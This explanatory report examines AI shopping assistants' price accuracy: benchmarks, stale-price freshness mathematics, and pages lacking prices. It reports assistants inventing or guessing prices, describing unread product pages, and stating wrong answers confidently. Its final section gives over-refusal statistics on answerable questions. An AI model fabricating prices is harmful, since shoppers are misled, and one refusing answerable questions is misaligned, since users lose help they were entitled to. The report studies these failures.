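*AgenticShop* has 350 shopping tasks built from the purchase histories and reviews of Amazon customers. An AI model, GPT-5 mini, turned each history into a description of the shopper and a checklist of 19 or 20 requirements covering brand, price, reviews, functions, appearance and terms of purchase such as delivery. The shopper names an exact product in some tasks, and in others mentions only a type of product or is just browsing. The assistant receives the description and the request, searches the open web, and returns a list of products with links.

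Software then opens each link, takes screenshots of the page and extracts the product's details. GPT-5 mini marks each requirement on the checklist as met or not met, and the score is the average share of requirements that the products meet. The researchers compared a sample of these verdicts with those of human judges. GPT-5 mini agreed with the judges almost as closely (0.73) as the judges agreed with each other (0.77), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

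The researchers tested four AI assistants from 2025 with web search. The companies that make these assistants have since replaced the underlying models, so the scores are a better guide to the ways assistants fail than to how often they fail today.

| Assistant | Requirements met, exact product named | The same, working links only | Bad links, all tasks | Right brand and type found, exact product named |
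|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 38% | 43% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38% | 45% | 30% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 39% | 51% | 72% |
| Perplexity Pro | 23% | 39% | 56% | 46% |

A score of 38% means that the recommended products met 38% of a long list of wishes, many of which GPT-5 mini had inferred from old purchases. It doesn't mean that 62% of what ChatGPT wrote was false. The checklists also capture those wishes imperfectly. When the researchers used them to predict which of two products a customer had rated higher, the predictions were right 81% of the time.

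The last column is more relevant to prices, since an assistant that finds the wrong product will usually quote the wrong price. Even when the shopper gave a product's exact name, ChatGPT found something of the right brand and type only 70% of the time, and Perplexity did so less than half the time.

Bad links account for much of the difference between the assistants. ChatGPT leads Perplexity by 15 percentage points on named products across all tasks, but by only four points in cases where every link worked. Most bad links led to pages that didn't exist, though some led to a list of search results instead of a product. About 18% of all ChatGPT's recommendations linked to a nonexistent page.

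The researchers also tested four web agents, programs that operate a browser by clicking and scrolling as a person would. Between 33% and 59% of their links were bad. The researchers found that Gemini's search tool, rather than the language model, sometimes supplied an invalid address. The model then wrote a detailed description of a product whose page it could not have read. Separate tests of source credit check whether a working page supports the figure beside the link.

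*AgenticShop* reports that about 70% of the failures on price requirements came from products that cost more than the shopper wanted to pay. This is a share of the failures, not of all recommended products. The researchers suggest two reasons. Prices differ between versions of a product and change often, and a budget such as "under $50 including shipping" requires the assistant to add up amounts from different parts of a page.

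Some of the web agents also mistook the price of a neighbouring product in an advertisement for the price of the one they were examining. Others correctly noticed that a product was over budget but gave it as their answer anyway, without trying another shop.

*AgenticShop* has no score for human shoppers, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the difficulty of the task. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a test from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, includes one. The team assembled 145 tasks with the help of 35 experts, who spent over 1,000 hours on them. One task describes a gamer who wants a monitor for a desk 60 cm deep. The monitor must show fast movement without blur, connect to a games console and two computers, resist glare from a west-facing window, keep its colours accurate and turn upright. The request doesn't mention a budget.

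For each question, annotators checked candidate products and listed those that met every requirement. The researchers removed questions with more than ten suitable products and questions that most of the AI systems had answered correctly. This selection lowers the scores, so they don't measure how often the systems succeed in everyday shopping.

The main score, called F1, is a kind of average of two measures. Precision is the share of recommended products that are on the verified list, and recall is the share of the list that the system found. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either measure is low. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a precision of 13.5% and a recall of 26.0%, for a score of 17.8%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.8%. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which browse for longer before answering, each scored about 22.5%.

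The human experts scored only 30.0%. They found slightly fewer of the suitable products than GPT-5.2 did, but 38.5% of their suggestions were on the list, nearly three times the share for GPT-5.2. The AI systems suggested many products and were poor at excluding unsuitable ones. Web search helped GPT-5.2 find many more suitable products but hardly reduced the proportion of unsuitable ones. Without search, 12.1% of its suggestions were on the list, and it found 16.0% of the suitable products.

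This score treats a near miss as a complete miss, so Tou and colleagues also measured the share of individual requirements that each recommended product met. That share was 52% for GPT-5.2, 57% for Gemini 3 Pro and 68% for the experts. A product that meets about half of a buyer's requirements may still be unusable, for example if a monitor doesn't fit on the desk.

Smarter Sorting, which sells software for classifying products, tested five assistants in January 2026. It took each assistant through five steps for each of 100 products, from a first request for advice to the checkout (2,500 steps in total). The fourth step covered the price, retailer, stock and delivery date. Over half of the answers at this step failed, but a failure could concern any of these details. Smarter Sorting also accepted prices within "reasonable tolerance bands" without stating how wide they were, so its results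 don't give a price error rate.

Its list of common mistakes is more helpful. The most frequent was confusing variants of a product, such as the wrong size, shade or edition, which happened 234 times. Because each step depended on the one before, an assistant that chose the wrong variant early tended to carry the mistake through to the price and the checkout. This fits Product.ai's data, in which near misses were scarce, although Smarter Sorting also benefits commercially if retailers worry about such confusion.

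OpenAI's own figures for shopping research, the ChatGPT feature it launched in November 2025, belong with these tests of requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products* gives the scores from OpenAI's test of "product accuracy":

| System | Type | Products that met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | Ordinary ChatGPT with web search | 37% |
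| GPT-5-Thinking-mini | Small general-purpose model | 52% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | Larger general-purpose model | 56% |
| Shopping research | Specialised shopping tool | 64% |

The 52% for shopping research cited earlier from Search Engine Journal is therefore wrong. MediaPost's *OpenAI Adds Shopping Research For Product Discovery* makes the same mistake. The 52% is the score of GPT-5-Thinking-mini, the model OpenAI trained further to make the shopping tool. After OpenAI's extra training, the finished tool scored 12 percentage points higher than that model and 27 points higher than ordinary ChatGPT search.

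In its announcement, OpenAI defines product accuracy as the percentage of products in each response that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour, material and specifications. It tested this on difficult requests with many conditions, which it wrote or selected itself. An assistant can score highly on this measure while quoting wrong prices. Suppose a shopper wants black headphones for less than $275, and the assistant recommends the Tarn 2 at $229 when the real price is $249. The recommendation counts as a success because the headphones are black and within the budget. A white pair would count as a failure even if the assistant quoted its price correctly.

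In the same announcement, OpenAI says it also tested internally how accurately its models cite product details from the web. These tests would come much closer to measuring price accuracy. OpenAI reports that the shopping model did better on them than its other models, but gives no error rate.

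## Why are prices out of date by the time they are quoted?

An assistant usually works from a stored copy of a price, which is out of date if the shop has changed the price since the copy was made. This is more likely when the copy is older or the shop changes its prices more often. A copy may be minutes or years old, and a price may last for an hour or a year.

### Where the delays arise

Suppose the maker of the Tarn 2, an invented pair of headphones, cut the price from $279 to $249 at 9 a.m. last Tuesday. The old price can still appear in at least six places.

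A price can be out of date even on the maker's own website. Many shops store ready-made copies of their pages so that they load quickly. For a few minutes after a price drops from $279 to $249, a page may still show $279 while the checkout charges $249.

The product feed can add a longer delay. AdTribes, whose software produces feeds for online shops, advises that an hourly or daily refresh suits most of them. Commercetools says OpenAI accepts updates every 15 minutes, but if the maker exports its feed only once a day, at 2 a.m., a price changed at 9 a.m. reaches OpenAI 17 hours later.

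If the assistant relies on a search engine, the delay depends on the engine's crawler, a program that visits web pages and stores copies of them. A price cut normally appears in the engine's copy only after the crawler returns to the page, which may take hours for a large shop and weeks for an obscure one.

The company behind the assistant also stores its own product data, which may take time to update. OpenAI gives no figure for this delay.

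Old articles are a different problem. If a magazine announced in July that the Tarn 2 was on sale for $199, the article may stay online for years with that price in it. Even a copy that the search engine made this morning would show a price that expired in July.

Finally, prices can go out of date within the conversation itself. A shopper who asked on Monday and reopens the chat on Friday sees Monday's prices. If they then ask which pair was the cheapest, the model may answer from the earlier messages without searching again. ChatGPT users can save products to a library, but OpenAI's instructions don't mention whether the saved prices update.

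Several of these delays can add up in one answer. For example, 17 hours might pass before the feed includes a new price, and a few more before OpenAI processes it. The price might then remain in a chat for four days.

### How likely is an old copy to be wrong?

Search engines had this problem long before AI assistants did, and the standard way to analyse it comes from two Stanford computer scientists, Cho and Garcia-Molina. Their paper, *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, treats changes to a web page as a Poisson process, which means that they happen at random and independently of one another, but at a constant average rate.

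Let r be the average number of price changes per day and a the age of the copy in days. Divide the copy's age into n short intervals. The chance of a change in any one interval is about ra/n, so the chance that the price has survived all of them is (1 − ra/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−ra), where e is about 2.718. The copy is therefore stale with probability

1 − e^(−ra)

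A search engine holds copies of many ages. If it refreshes each one every I days, then at any moment their ages are spread evenly between 0 and I. Averaging e^(−ra) over those ages gives the share of copies that are current:

(1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

The table applies both formulas to two illustrative rates, one for ordinary times and one for a busy sale.

| Illustrative rate | Day-old copy is stale | Week-old copy is stale | Current with daily refresh | Current with weekly refresh |
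|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change a month | 3% | 21% | 98% | 89% |
| One change every two days | 39% | 97% | 79% | 28% |

A daily refresh is therefore good enough for a price that changes once a month, but during the sale it leaves about one price in five out of date. Any further delay makes this worse. If each copy is already d days old when it reaches the assistant, the share of prices that are current is multiplied by e^(−rd). During the sale, half a day of processing would reduce that share from 79% to 61%.

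Refreshing a copy as often as the price changes doesn't keep it current either. With one change and one refresh a day on average, only 63% of copies are current, because a price may change twice one day and not at all the next, and the refresh always comes some time after the change. To keep 80% current, a search engine has to refresh about twice as often as prices change. Refreshing at regular intervals also helps. If the refreshes came at random moments, still once a day on average, only 50% of copies would be current. An assistant that updated a product's price only when somebody happened to ask about it could have much the same problem.

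Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that pages change at random by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the pattern expected from random change. Random change is still the most standard assumption in the field, according to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025). But the 1999 test covered web pages of all kinds, not prices in particular, and daily visits can't distinguish one change in a day from several.

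### How often online prices change

For ordinary goods, the best measurements of r come from Australia. *Shifts in Australian Price-setting Behaviour around Large Shocks* (2026), from Australia's central bank, uses about 549 million prices from the websites of up to 61 large retailers. The national statistics office collected them every few days between 2016 and 2023. The paper fits a model with the same exponential form as Cho and Garcia-Molina's and estimates that 14% of advertised prices, which include sale prices, stay the same for 90 days, compared with 51% of regular prices.

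These shares can be converted into rates. If e^(−90r) = 0.14, then r is about 0.022 changes a day, or one change every 46 days. The same calculation for regular prices gives one change every 134 days. Both rates are lower than the illustrative rate of one change a month. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than these estimates, because the data would miss a price that changed and changed back between two collections.

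The Australian data cover clothes, homewares and electronics but not food. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain, 5.5% of food prices changed in an average week between April 2023 and December 2024, according to the Banque de France (2025). During the high inflation of the preceding year, the figure was 8.6%.

Large American websites seem to change their prices much more often. Decodo's *The Pricing Game Begins* reports 19.3 changes a week for each product it tracked on Amazon in 2025, and 3.8 a week at the electronics chain Best Buy. Televisions and audio equipment averaged only 0.9 changes a week across all 37 retailers in the data.

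| Prices measured | Average time between changes | Day-old copy is stale | Week-old copy is stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian regular prices | 134 days | 0.7% | 5% |
| Australian advertised prices | 46 days | 2% | 14% |
| US televisions and audio (Decodo) | 8 days | 12% | 59% |
| Best Buy (Decodo) | 1.8 days | 42% | 98% |
| Amazon (Decodo) | 9 hours | 94% | Nearly 100% |

Decodo's figures need more caution than the Australian ones. The company sells tools for collecting data from websites, so it benefits if people think that prices change constantly. Its figures for Walmart are also inconsistent, with 6.7 price changes a week per product in one and a change every 2.8 days, or 2.5 a week, in the other. A day-old copy of a price would be out of date 62% of the time at the higher rate and 30% at the lower.

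The sample may also be small. Retail Brew's *Amazon, Walmart, and Kroger among retailers shifting prices most often* (2026) reports that Decodo counted 116,509 price changes on Amazon in 2025. At 19.3 changes per product per week, about 116 products would produce that total, and Amazon sells many millions.

An average rate also hides large differences in how often products change price. Decodo classed 35% of the products it tracked as highly volatile and 40% as stable. Suppose that half of a shop's prices change once a day on average and the other half never change. The average across the shop is one change every two days, for which the formula predicts that 39% of day-old copies are stale. The real share is 32%, because many of the changes are to prices whose copies were probably stale already. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore tends to overstate the share of stale copies.

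These rates give a rough idea of how old the assistants' prices would have to be to explain the errors in the tests. At the Australian rate for advertised prices, copies about a week old would produce Product.ai's error rate of 15%. At the rate Decodo gives for Best Buy, copies seven hours old would be enough. Both are upper limits on the typical age, since some of the errors surely had other causes, such as confusion between product models.

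In the Australian data, most changes to regular prices were between a 5% cut and a 10% rise, while sale prices moved by round amounts such as 25%, 40% or 50%. A copy made before a regular change will usually be off by a few dollars, but one made before the start or end of a sale will be off by 25% or more. For example, missing a 25% discount on a $1,200 laptop would produce an error of $300, the median error in Product.ai's test.

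Star ratings go out of date much more slowly, at least for products with many reviews. The Tarn 2 averages 4.6 stars from 2,140 buyers on the maker's site. If the next 20 buyers all gave it one star, the average would still round to 4.6. But if a product had only five reviews, all with five stars, a single one-star review would lower its average to 4.3, so an old copy of a new product's rating is less reliable.

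### Why a crawler may neglect the fastest-changing prices

It seems natural for a search engine to visit a page more often if its price changes more often. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that this can be a mistake. Suppose there are five pages, which change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day in total. To keep as many copies as possible current, it should visit them as follows:

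| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of visits per day | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |

A search engine's crawler should never visit the page that changes most, because its copy would be out of date within hours and the visit would be more useful on another page. A search engine that followed this policy would have accurate prices for most products but outdated prices for those that shops reprice all day.

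Real search engines have reasons to depart from it. They can give more weight to popular pages, and *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes that this substantially changes the best schedule. They may also take into account how old a stale copy is, not only whether it is stale. If the aim is to keep the average age down, the page that changes five times a day should get slightly more visits than the others. The search engines behind AI assistants don't publish their schedules, so an outsider can't tell which products they neglect.

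### When many prices go stale together

The random-change model is least reliable during sales, because shops decide in advance when a sale will start and end. If a shop puts 10,000 products on sale until midnight on Sunday, and a search engine refreshes each product's price once a day, with the refreshes spread evenly over 24 hours, virtually all the stored prices are wrong one minute after midnight. At 6 a.m. on Monday 75% are still wrong, at noon 50%, and by the following midnight none.

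If the shop holds one such sale a month, each price changes twice a month, and on average about 3.3% of the stored prices are wrong over the month. The random-change formula gives the same average but is badly wrong for Monday morning. Shoppers also ask more questions around sales, so the share of answers with a stale price will be higher than the share of stored prices that are stale.

Sales start and end often enough that a quoted price can be out of date. Zalando, a large European fashion website, has a sale on for about 35% of the year, and each sale lasts 6.2 days on average, according to Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026) in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*. That works out at about 20 sales a year, with one starting or ending roughly every nine days. Zalando also adjusts prices during each sale, daily or even more often.

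Prices can also change on a schedule outside sales. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* compares the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines in the United States. Two could change their prices within an hour and one did so daily, but the other two updated theirs early every Sunday morning. For those two, the age of a copy matters less than whether a Sunday morning has passed since the crawler's visit. A six-day-old copy is still reliable on a Saturday, but one made that night may be wrong the next morning.

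The formula doesn't account for how temporary sales affect old copies. The Australian researchers describe "V-shaped" sales, in which a price drops and returns to its old level or higher within three months. If a search engine stored the Tarn 2's price as $249 just before a one-week sale at $199, the copy would be wrong during the sale and could be right again afterwards. A copy from the middle of the sale would be right for a few days and then wrong, perhaps for months. The worst source is an article about the sale, because the magazine chose to report the price for being unusual. In Keetrax's Black Friday test, Gemini's $99 air fryer offer had already ended.

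Shops also change their prices in response to one another. Eunsun Kim, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, recorded the prices of 216 products, including headphones and vacuum cleaners, at large US retailers about every two hours from November 2024 to June 2025. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals* reports that Amazon raised a price in roughly 10% of cases when no rival had just done so, but in more than 30% shortly after a rival's increase. The increases that followed a rival's were concentrated in the first few hours, and about 40% of Amazon's responses matched the rival's new price.

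Price matching makes it harder to catch a stale price by comparing shops. Suppose Walmart raises the price of some headphones from $98 to $109 in the morning and Amazon matches it by the afternoon. An assistant using copies of both pages from the previous day would find $98 at both shops. The agreement would look reassuring, but both prices would be out of date.

### Old products at current prices

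An assistant can also quote today's price for a product that its maker has replaced. Fresher price data doesn't help, because the price is already correct.

Stevie Bonifield, a reporter for the technology site The Verge, came across the problem in November 2025 and described it in *My AI shopping assistants are stuck in the past*. Bonifield asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot for a good smartwatch to go with a particular Android phone, the CMF Phone 1. All four recommended at least one watch that had a newer version:

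| Assistant | Older watch it recommended | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Garmin Vivoactive 5, its first choice | Vivoactive 6 |
| Gemini | Google Pixel Watch 2 | Pixel Watch 4 |
| Perplexity | Samsung Galaxy Watch 4, from 2021 | Several later models |
| Copilot | CMF Watch Pro 2 | CMF Watch Pro 3 |

ChatGPT used its shopping research feature, which took about ten minutes, so a longer search didn't prevent the problem. Gemini mentioned some of the latest watches, but all three in its comparison table were from 2022 or 2023.

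Bonifield then asked for the best "current" smartwatches for the same phone. This time all four assistants suggested the CMF Watch Pro 3, though they still suggested older watches too. Gemini had already suggested it the first time but Copilot had missed it, so the wording seems to have mattered. Bonifield suggested that the assistants might have passed over newer watches because those had fewer reviews. Training may also have contributed, since ChatGPT's choice of products depends partly on what the model generates before it searches.

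Recommending an older watch can be reasonable. The Vivoactive 5 was still widely available, and some buyers would happily give up the Vivoactive 6's extra storage and better GPS to save money. But a shopper who didn't know about the newer model couldn't make that choice.

The test used one request in two wordings, so it can't show how often assistants recommend outdated products. The companies have also replaced the underlying models since then, and The Verge doesn't seem to have repeated the test. But the training data of newer models also goes out of date, because makers of watches and phones tend to release a new version about once a year. If release dates are spread evenly over the year, training data that ended six months ago will lack the latest version of about half of these products. After a year it will lack nearly all of the latest versions, and the model will depend on search to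 find them. By August 2026 Victoria Song, a reviewer at The Verge, was testing the Pixel Watch 5 for *The wearable future is stuck in weird, experimental, existential limbo*, so the Pixel Watch 4, which was new when Bonifield went shopping, is now outdated too.

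## Why does an assistant give a price when the page shows none?

Sometimes the assistant's software finds no price on the seller's page, either because the seller doesn't publish one or because the software can't read it. The assistant could tell the shopper this, but in a test published in October 2026, nearly four in five answers gave a price anyway. Some of those prices probably came from other websites and may have been right, but others were wrong. Assistants give a price in these cases partly because the usual tests of language models reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know".

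### Why software can't see some prices

At its simplest, a program reads a page by requesting it and taking the text that the server sends back. A browser also runs the page's scripts, and on some sites a script fetches the price and displays it. A shopper then sees $249 where the simple program finds no price. Manic (2026), in *A Third Of Fintech Is Invisible To AI Agents*, measured 274 homepages of financial technology companies and found that 36% returned less than 80% of their content without scripts. This suggests that missing content is common on such sites, but it doesn't show how often prices are missing, because the study covered homepages rather than price lists.

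Search Engine Journal describes a test in which the firm Siteline had an AI agent look up the prices of business software. The agent opened the price page of Zendesk, which makes customer service software, but couldn't read the table of plans because a script generated it, so it took figures from third-party blogs. It couldn't access the price page of Braze, a marketing service, and used numbers from G2 and Vendr, two websites about business software. In another case, the agent tried a price page that didn't exist, then again turned to third parties.

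Websites can also block automated visitors on purpose. Seoteric's *Where AI Agents Get Stuck on Your Site* summarises the analyst Kevin Indig's study of 100 business products, which found that agents failed most often on pricing. The causes Indig gives include such blocks, as well as prices inside images and PDF files.

Other prices appear only after the shopper does something. Recomaze, a firm that audits websites for their visibility to AI, gives the examples of members' prices that require a login and prices for made-to-order products that appear only in the basket. An ordinary shop can cause the same problem if its page for the Tarn 2 headphones shows no price until the shopper picks a colour.

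Finally, some sellers don't publish a price. In Siteline's test, 14% of the plans had no posted price and buyers had to ask a salesperson, while 65% had a price the agent could read. Unpublished prices are normal for business software, where the price may depend on the number of users. They are rare for headphones or vacuum cleaners, because an online shop has to show a price before anyone can buy.

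### What BeSeenByAI found

BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites get cited by AI systems, audited 1,101 pricing pages. An automated reader found no price on 32.8% of them, according to The News International. Roughly four in ten of the companies behind those pages had left the price out deliberately, because they gave it only in a sales call or it varied with usage or the number of users.

The other six in ten seemed to have done so by accident. Most of their pages contained no usable price. Scripts accounted for about 13% of either the accidental cases or all the pages without a readable price; it is unclear which. Either way, scripts were the cause on only 3% or 4% of the pages in the audit, so running them would have recovered few of the missing prices.

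BeSeenByAI then took 136 websites that showed no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, how much each brand cost. About 78.5% of the answers stated a price, compared with 96.7% for a control group of 50 pages that did show one. The share of answers without a price was therefore higher when the site showed none, at 21% rather than about 3%, but ideally it would have been much higher still.

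It would be wrong to conclude that the assistants invented 78.5% of the prices. A company may keep its prices off its website while its customers report them on a review site. BeSeenByAI's comparison of the three assistants gives a better idea of how many were wrong. Where it could compare their answers, the assistants gave different numbers for 39.2% of the sites. The researchers checked all 38 of these cases by hand:

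| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Was a price wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 | Not necessarily |
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 | Yes |
| Another business with the same name | 6 | Yes |
| Practically the same number | 4 | No |
| The researchers' own data error | 1 | Unknown |

If 38 cases were 39.2% of the sites, BeSeenByAI could compare answers for about 97 sites. At least one assistant was clearly wrong about 16 of them, or roughly one in six. The true number could be higher, because the researchers checked only disagreements and would have missed any wrong price the assistants agreed on. The News International doesn't explain how the researchers determined the right price for companies that publish none.

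When the price was clearly visible, the assistants disagreed about one-sixth as often. That supports BeSeenByAI's view that missing prices cause errors, but companies that hide their prices also tend to have complicated pricing, with more plans that an assistant could mix up. BeSeenByAI ran the test only once, and it benefits from the conclusion that unreadable prices are dangerous because it sells services to companies that want AI systems to read their websites.

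The audit also provides little evidence about ordinary shopping. It seems to have covered mostly subscriptions and business services, judging by its references to sales calls and numbers of users and by the review sites that the assistants cited. It is unlikely that a third of online shops' price pages lack a price. Shoppers are more likely to meet the problem with made-to-order goods, members' prices and shops that block automated visitors.

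### Three places the number can come from

Pennerly, an invented bookkeeping service, gives its prices only by phone. An assistant tells a shop owner that Pennerly costs $49 a month. The assistant could have taken that number from another website or from its training data, or made it up.

| Origin | How the $49 arose | What a reader would find |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party page | A review site reported $49 last year | The figure is on a page that the assistant links to |
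| Memory | Pennerly used to publish $49, and the model's training text included it | No linked page has the figure, but an archived copy of Pennerly's site does |
| Invention | Similar services cost $40 to $60, and $49 is a plausible number | No page has the figure, and it may change when the reader asks again |

A remembered price also counts as invented, but it is more useful than a guess because it may be close to the current one.

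Opening the links is the most useful check. It also shows when a price belongs to a different company named Pennerly, a mix-up that affected six companies in BeSeenByAI's test. But the reader has to find the price on the linked page, because about two thirds of the answers in that test cited the brand's own site, and none of those sites contained a price.

If none of the linked pages shows the price, the reader can turn web search off and ask again in a new chat. CostBench's *What do AI assistants say your product costs?* uses a similar method, asking the same Gemini model for prices with and without search and comparing both sets of answers with CostBench's own records. If the assistant gives $49 again without search, the price probably came from its training. If it answers $39 on one attempt and $59 on the next, it is probably guessing. OpenAI researchers saw this when they asked DeepSeek-V3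 for one researcher's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Neither result is conclusive. A model can make the same guess every time, particularly if prices in a market tend to end in 9.

The wording of an answer isn't much help in spotting errors either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models' errors, found that 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for those that didn't. When the models answered questions that lacked a necessary detail, they mentioned the gap or stated their assumption only 5.7% of the time. An assistant that does this with prices will quote one of Pennerly's plans without mentioning the others, which would explain many of the 17 disagreements over plans and billing periods.

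Ben Pines, a co-founder of BeSeenByAI, told The News International that people shouldn't trust a price they can't find on the brand's own pricing page. This advice is safe, but following it would mean rejecting some correct prices. AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) compared the prices ChatGPT gave for business software on 1 December with copies of the sellers' pricing pages from the same morning. Eight of the 17 answers it could assess contained at least one amount that wasn't on the page. AIBuilder Marketplace, which lists and reviews such software, doesn't count these as errors. An amount could have come from a help article or another region's price list, or ChatGPT could have divided an annual price by twelve. With only 17 answers, the true share could be from about 23% to 72%.

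How often assistants rely on third-party pages is also uncertain. Growth Unhinged, a newsletter for software companies, found that assistants cited a company's own pricing page first in only 12% of answers about software prices. But AIBuilder Marketplace found that 62 of the 73 sources ChatGPT cited were on the seller's own site. Growth Unhinged counted only pricing pages that were cited first, while AIBuilder Marketplace counted every cited source on any page of the seller's site. ChatGPT is also unusual, since it cited the company's pricing page first 38% of the time in Growth Unhinged's data, about three times the average.

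### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at Pennerly's price has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore better, even though it will be wrong four times out of five, and the same is true for any chance above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but may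 still score it below a fair answer that contains a false claim. A developer who trains a model to do well on these tests therefore also trains it to guess.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. The model can report a price if the search finds one, but if not, guessing still scores higher on average than answering that it found none.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

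p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. The model with a 20% chance of being right would lose seven points on average by guessing, so it should answer "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why models produce false facts. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to have seen each one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Prices are similar, since nothing in Pennerly's name indicates that it costs $49 rather than $59. A model's memory should therefore be least reliable for obscure products, whose prices are also the hardest to find by searching.

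This mathematical argument about incentives doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from the tests. It also places much of the responsibility on the field's habits, which is convenient for OpenAI, even though developers choose which scores to pursue. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds a cause in developers' own training methods. Developers train models on people's judgments of their answers, and people often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one.

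### Do models notice that the price is missing?

A page can be about the right product and still not give its price. Researchers at Google call retrieved material sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that explains the error without naming the laboratory is relevant but insufficient. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner review that doesn't list a price is insufficient for a question about price.

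The Google team's paper, *Sufficient Context* (2024), found that retrieving material made models less likely to abstain (say they had no answer). Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Some of this is desirable, because the material often contained the answer. The problem was clearer in Gemma, a smaller Google model, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any material and 66.1% with insufficient material. Pages that were relevant but didn't contain enough information seem to have made it more likely to answer.

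A newer test, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), found nearly the opposite. It gave 27 models 300 questions about additions to the video game Minecraft that were too recent to appear in the documents the models could search. One question was how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides. The documents covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. One model replied that the text didn't contain the answer, and another that the item didn't exist and so provided no points. A third, which had no documents, answered 8, but the right answer was 4.

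The researchers tested 40 combinations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. In 38 of them, one round of searching made the models more likely to answer that they didn't know. But when the models were allowed up to two more rounds, they became less likely to answer that way in 30 of the 40, and their accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The Minecraft questions are more like price questions than Google's are, because current prices are also newer than the model's training. If the result carries over to shopping, an assistant that keeps searching for a missing price may be more likely to give a wrong one.

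Telling models to abstain helps only partly. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, instructed 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99.3% of the unanswerable questions. All 12 were small enough to run on modest hardware, so the large models behind commercial assistants may well do better. But Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and how readily it abstains, and Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, found that neither size nor longer reasoning helped in their test of more than 30 models.

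Some recent models abstain often, but not always when they should. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, the models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only five percentage points on average. How often a model abstained therefore depended much more on its general caution than on whether a correct answer was available. But the models had no documents to consult, so the test measured how well they judged their own knowledge, not whether they could tell that a page lacked a price.

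### When refusing is also a mistake

An assistant that often refuses to give a price is less useful, and many of its refusals will be unnecessary. In *Sufficient Context*, models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the retrieved material was insufficient, mostly by using what they had learned in training. Requiring them to abstain in all such cases would have prevented those correct answers.

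*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from the text it received. When given true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained all 147 times, even on facts it knew. Without the instruction or any text, it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Such an instruction would lose fewer correct answers about prices, because a model's memory of them is so often out of date, but even an old price may help a shopper deciding between a $50 and a $500 vacuum cleaner.

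Models also refuse some questions that their documents answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 25.9% of answerable questions, GPT-5 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. Such refusals add up because most products have a published price. Phi-4, the model that guessed least in the test by Chen and colleagues, correctly refused 60% of the questions that its documents couldn't answer, but it also refused 18.3% of those they could. Suppose a shopping assistant with these rates receives 1,000 price questions, and the retrieved pages lack the price for 100 of them. It would correctly refuse 60 of those 100 and wrongly refuse about 165 of the other 900. Nearly three quarters of its refusals would be needless, so its developer would have good reason to make it less cautious.

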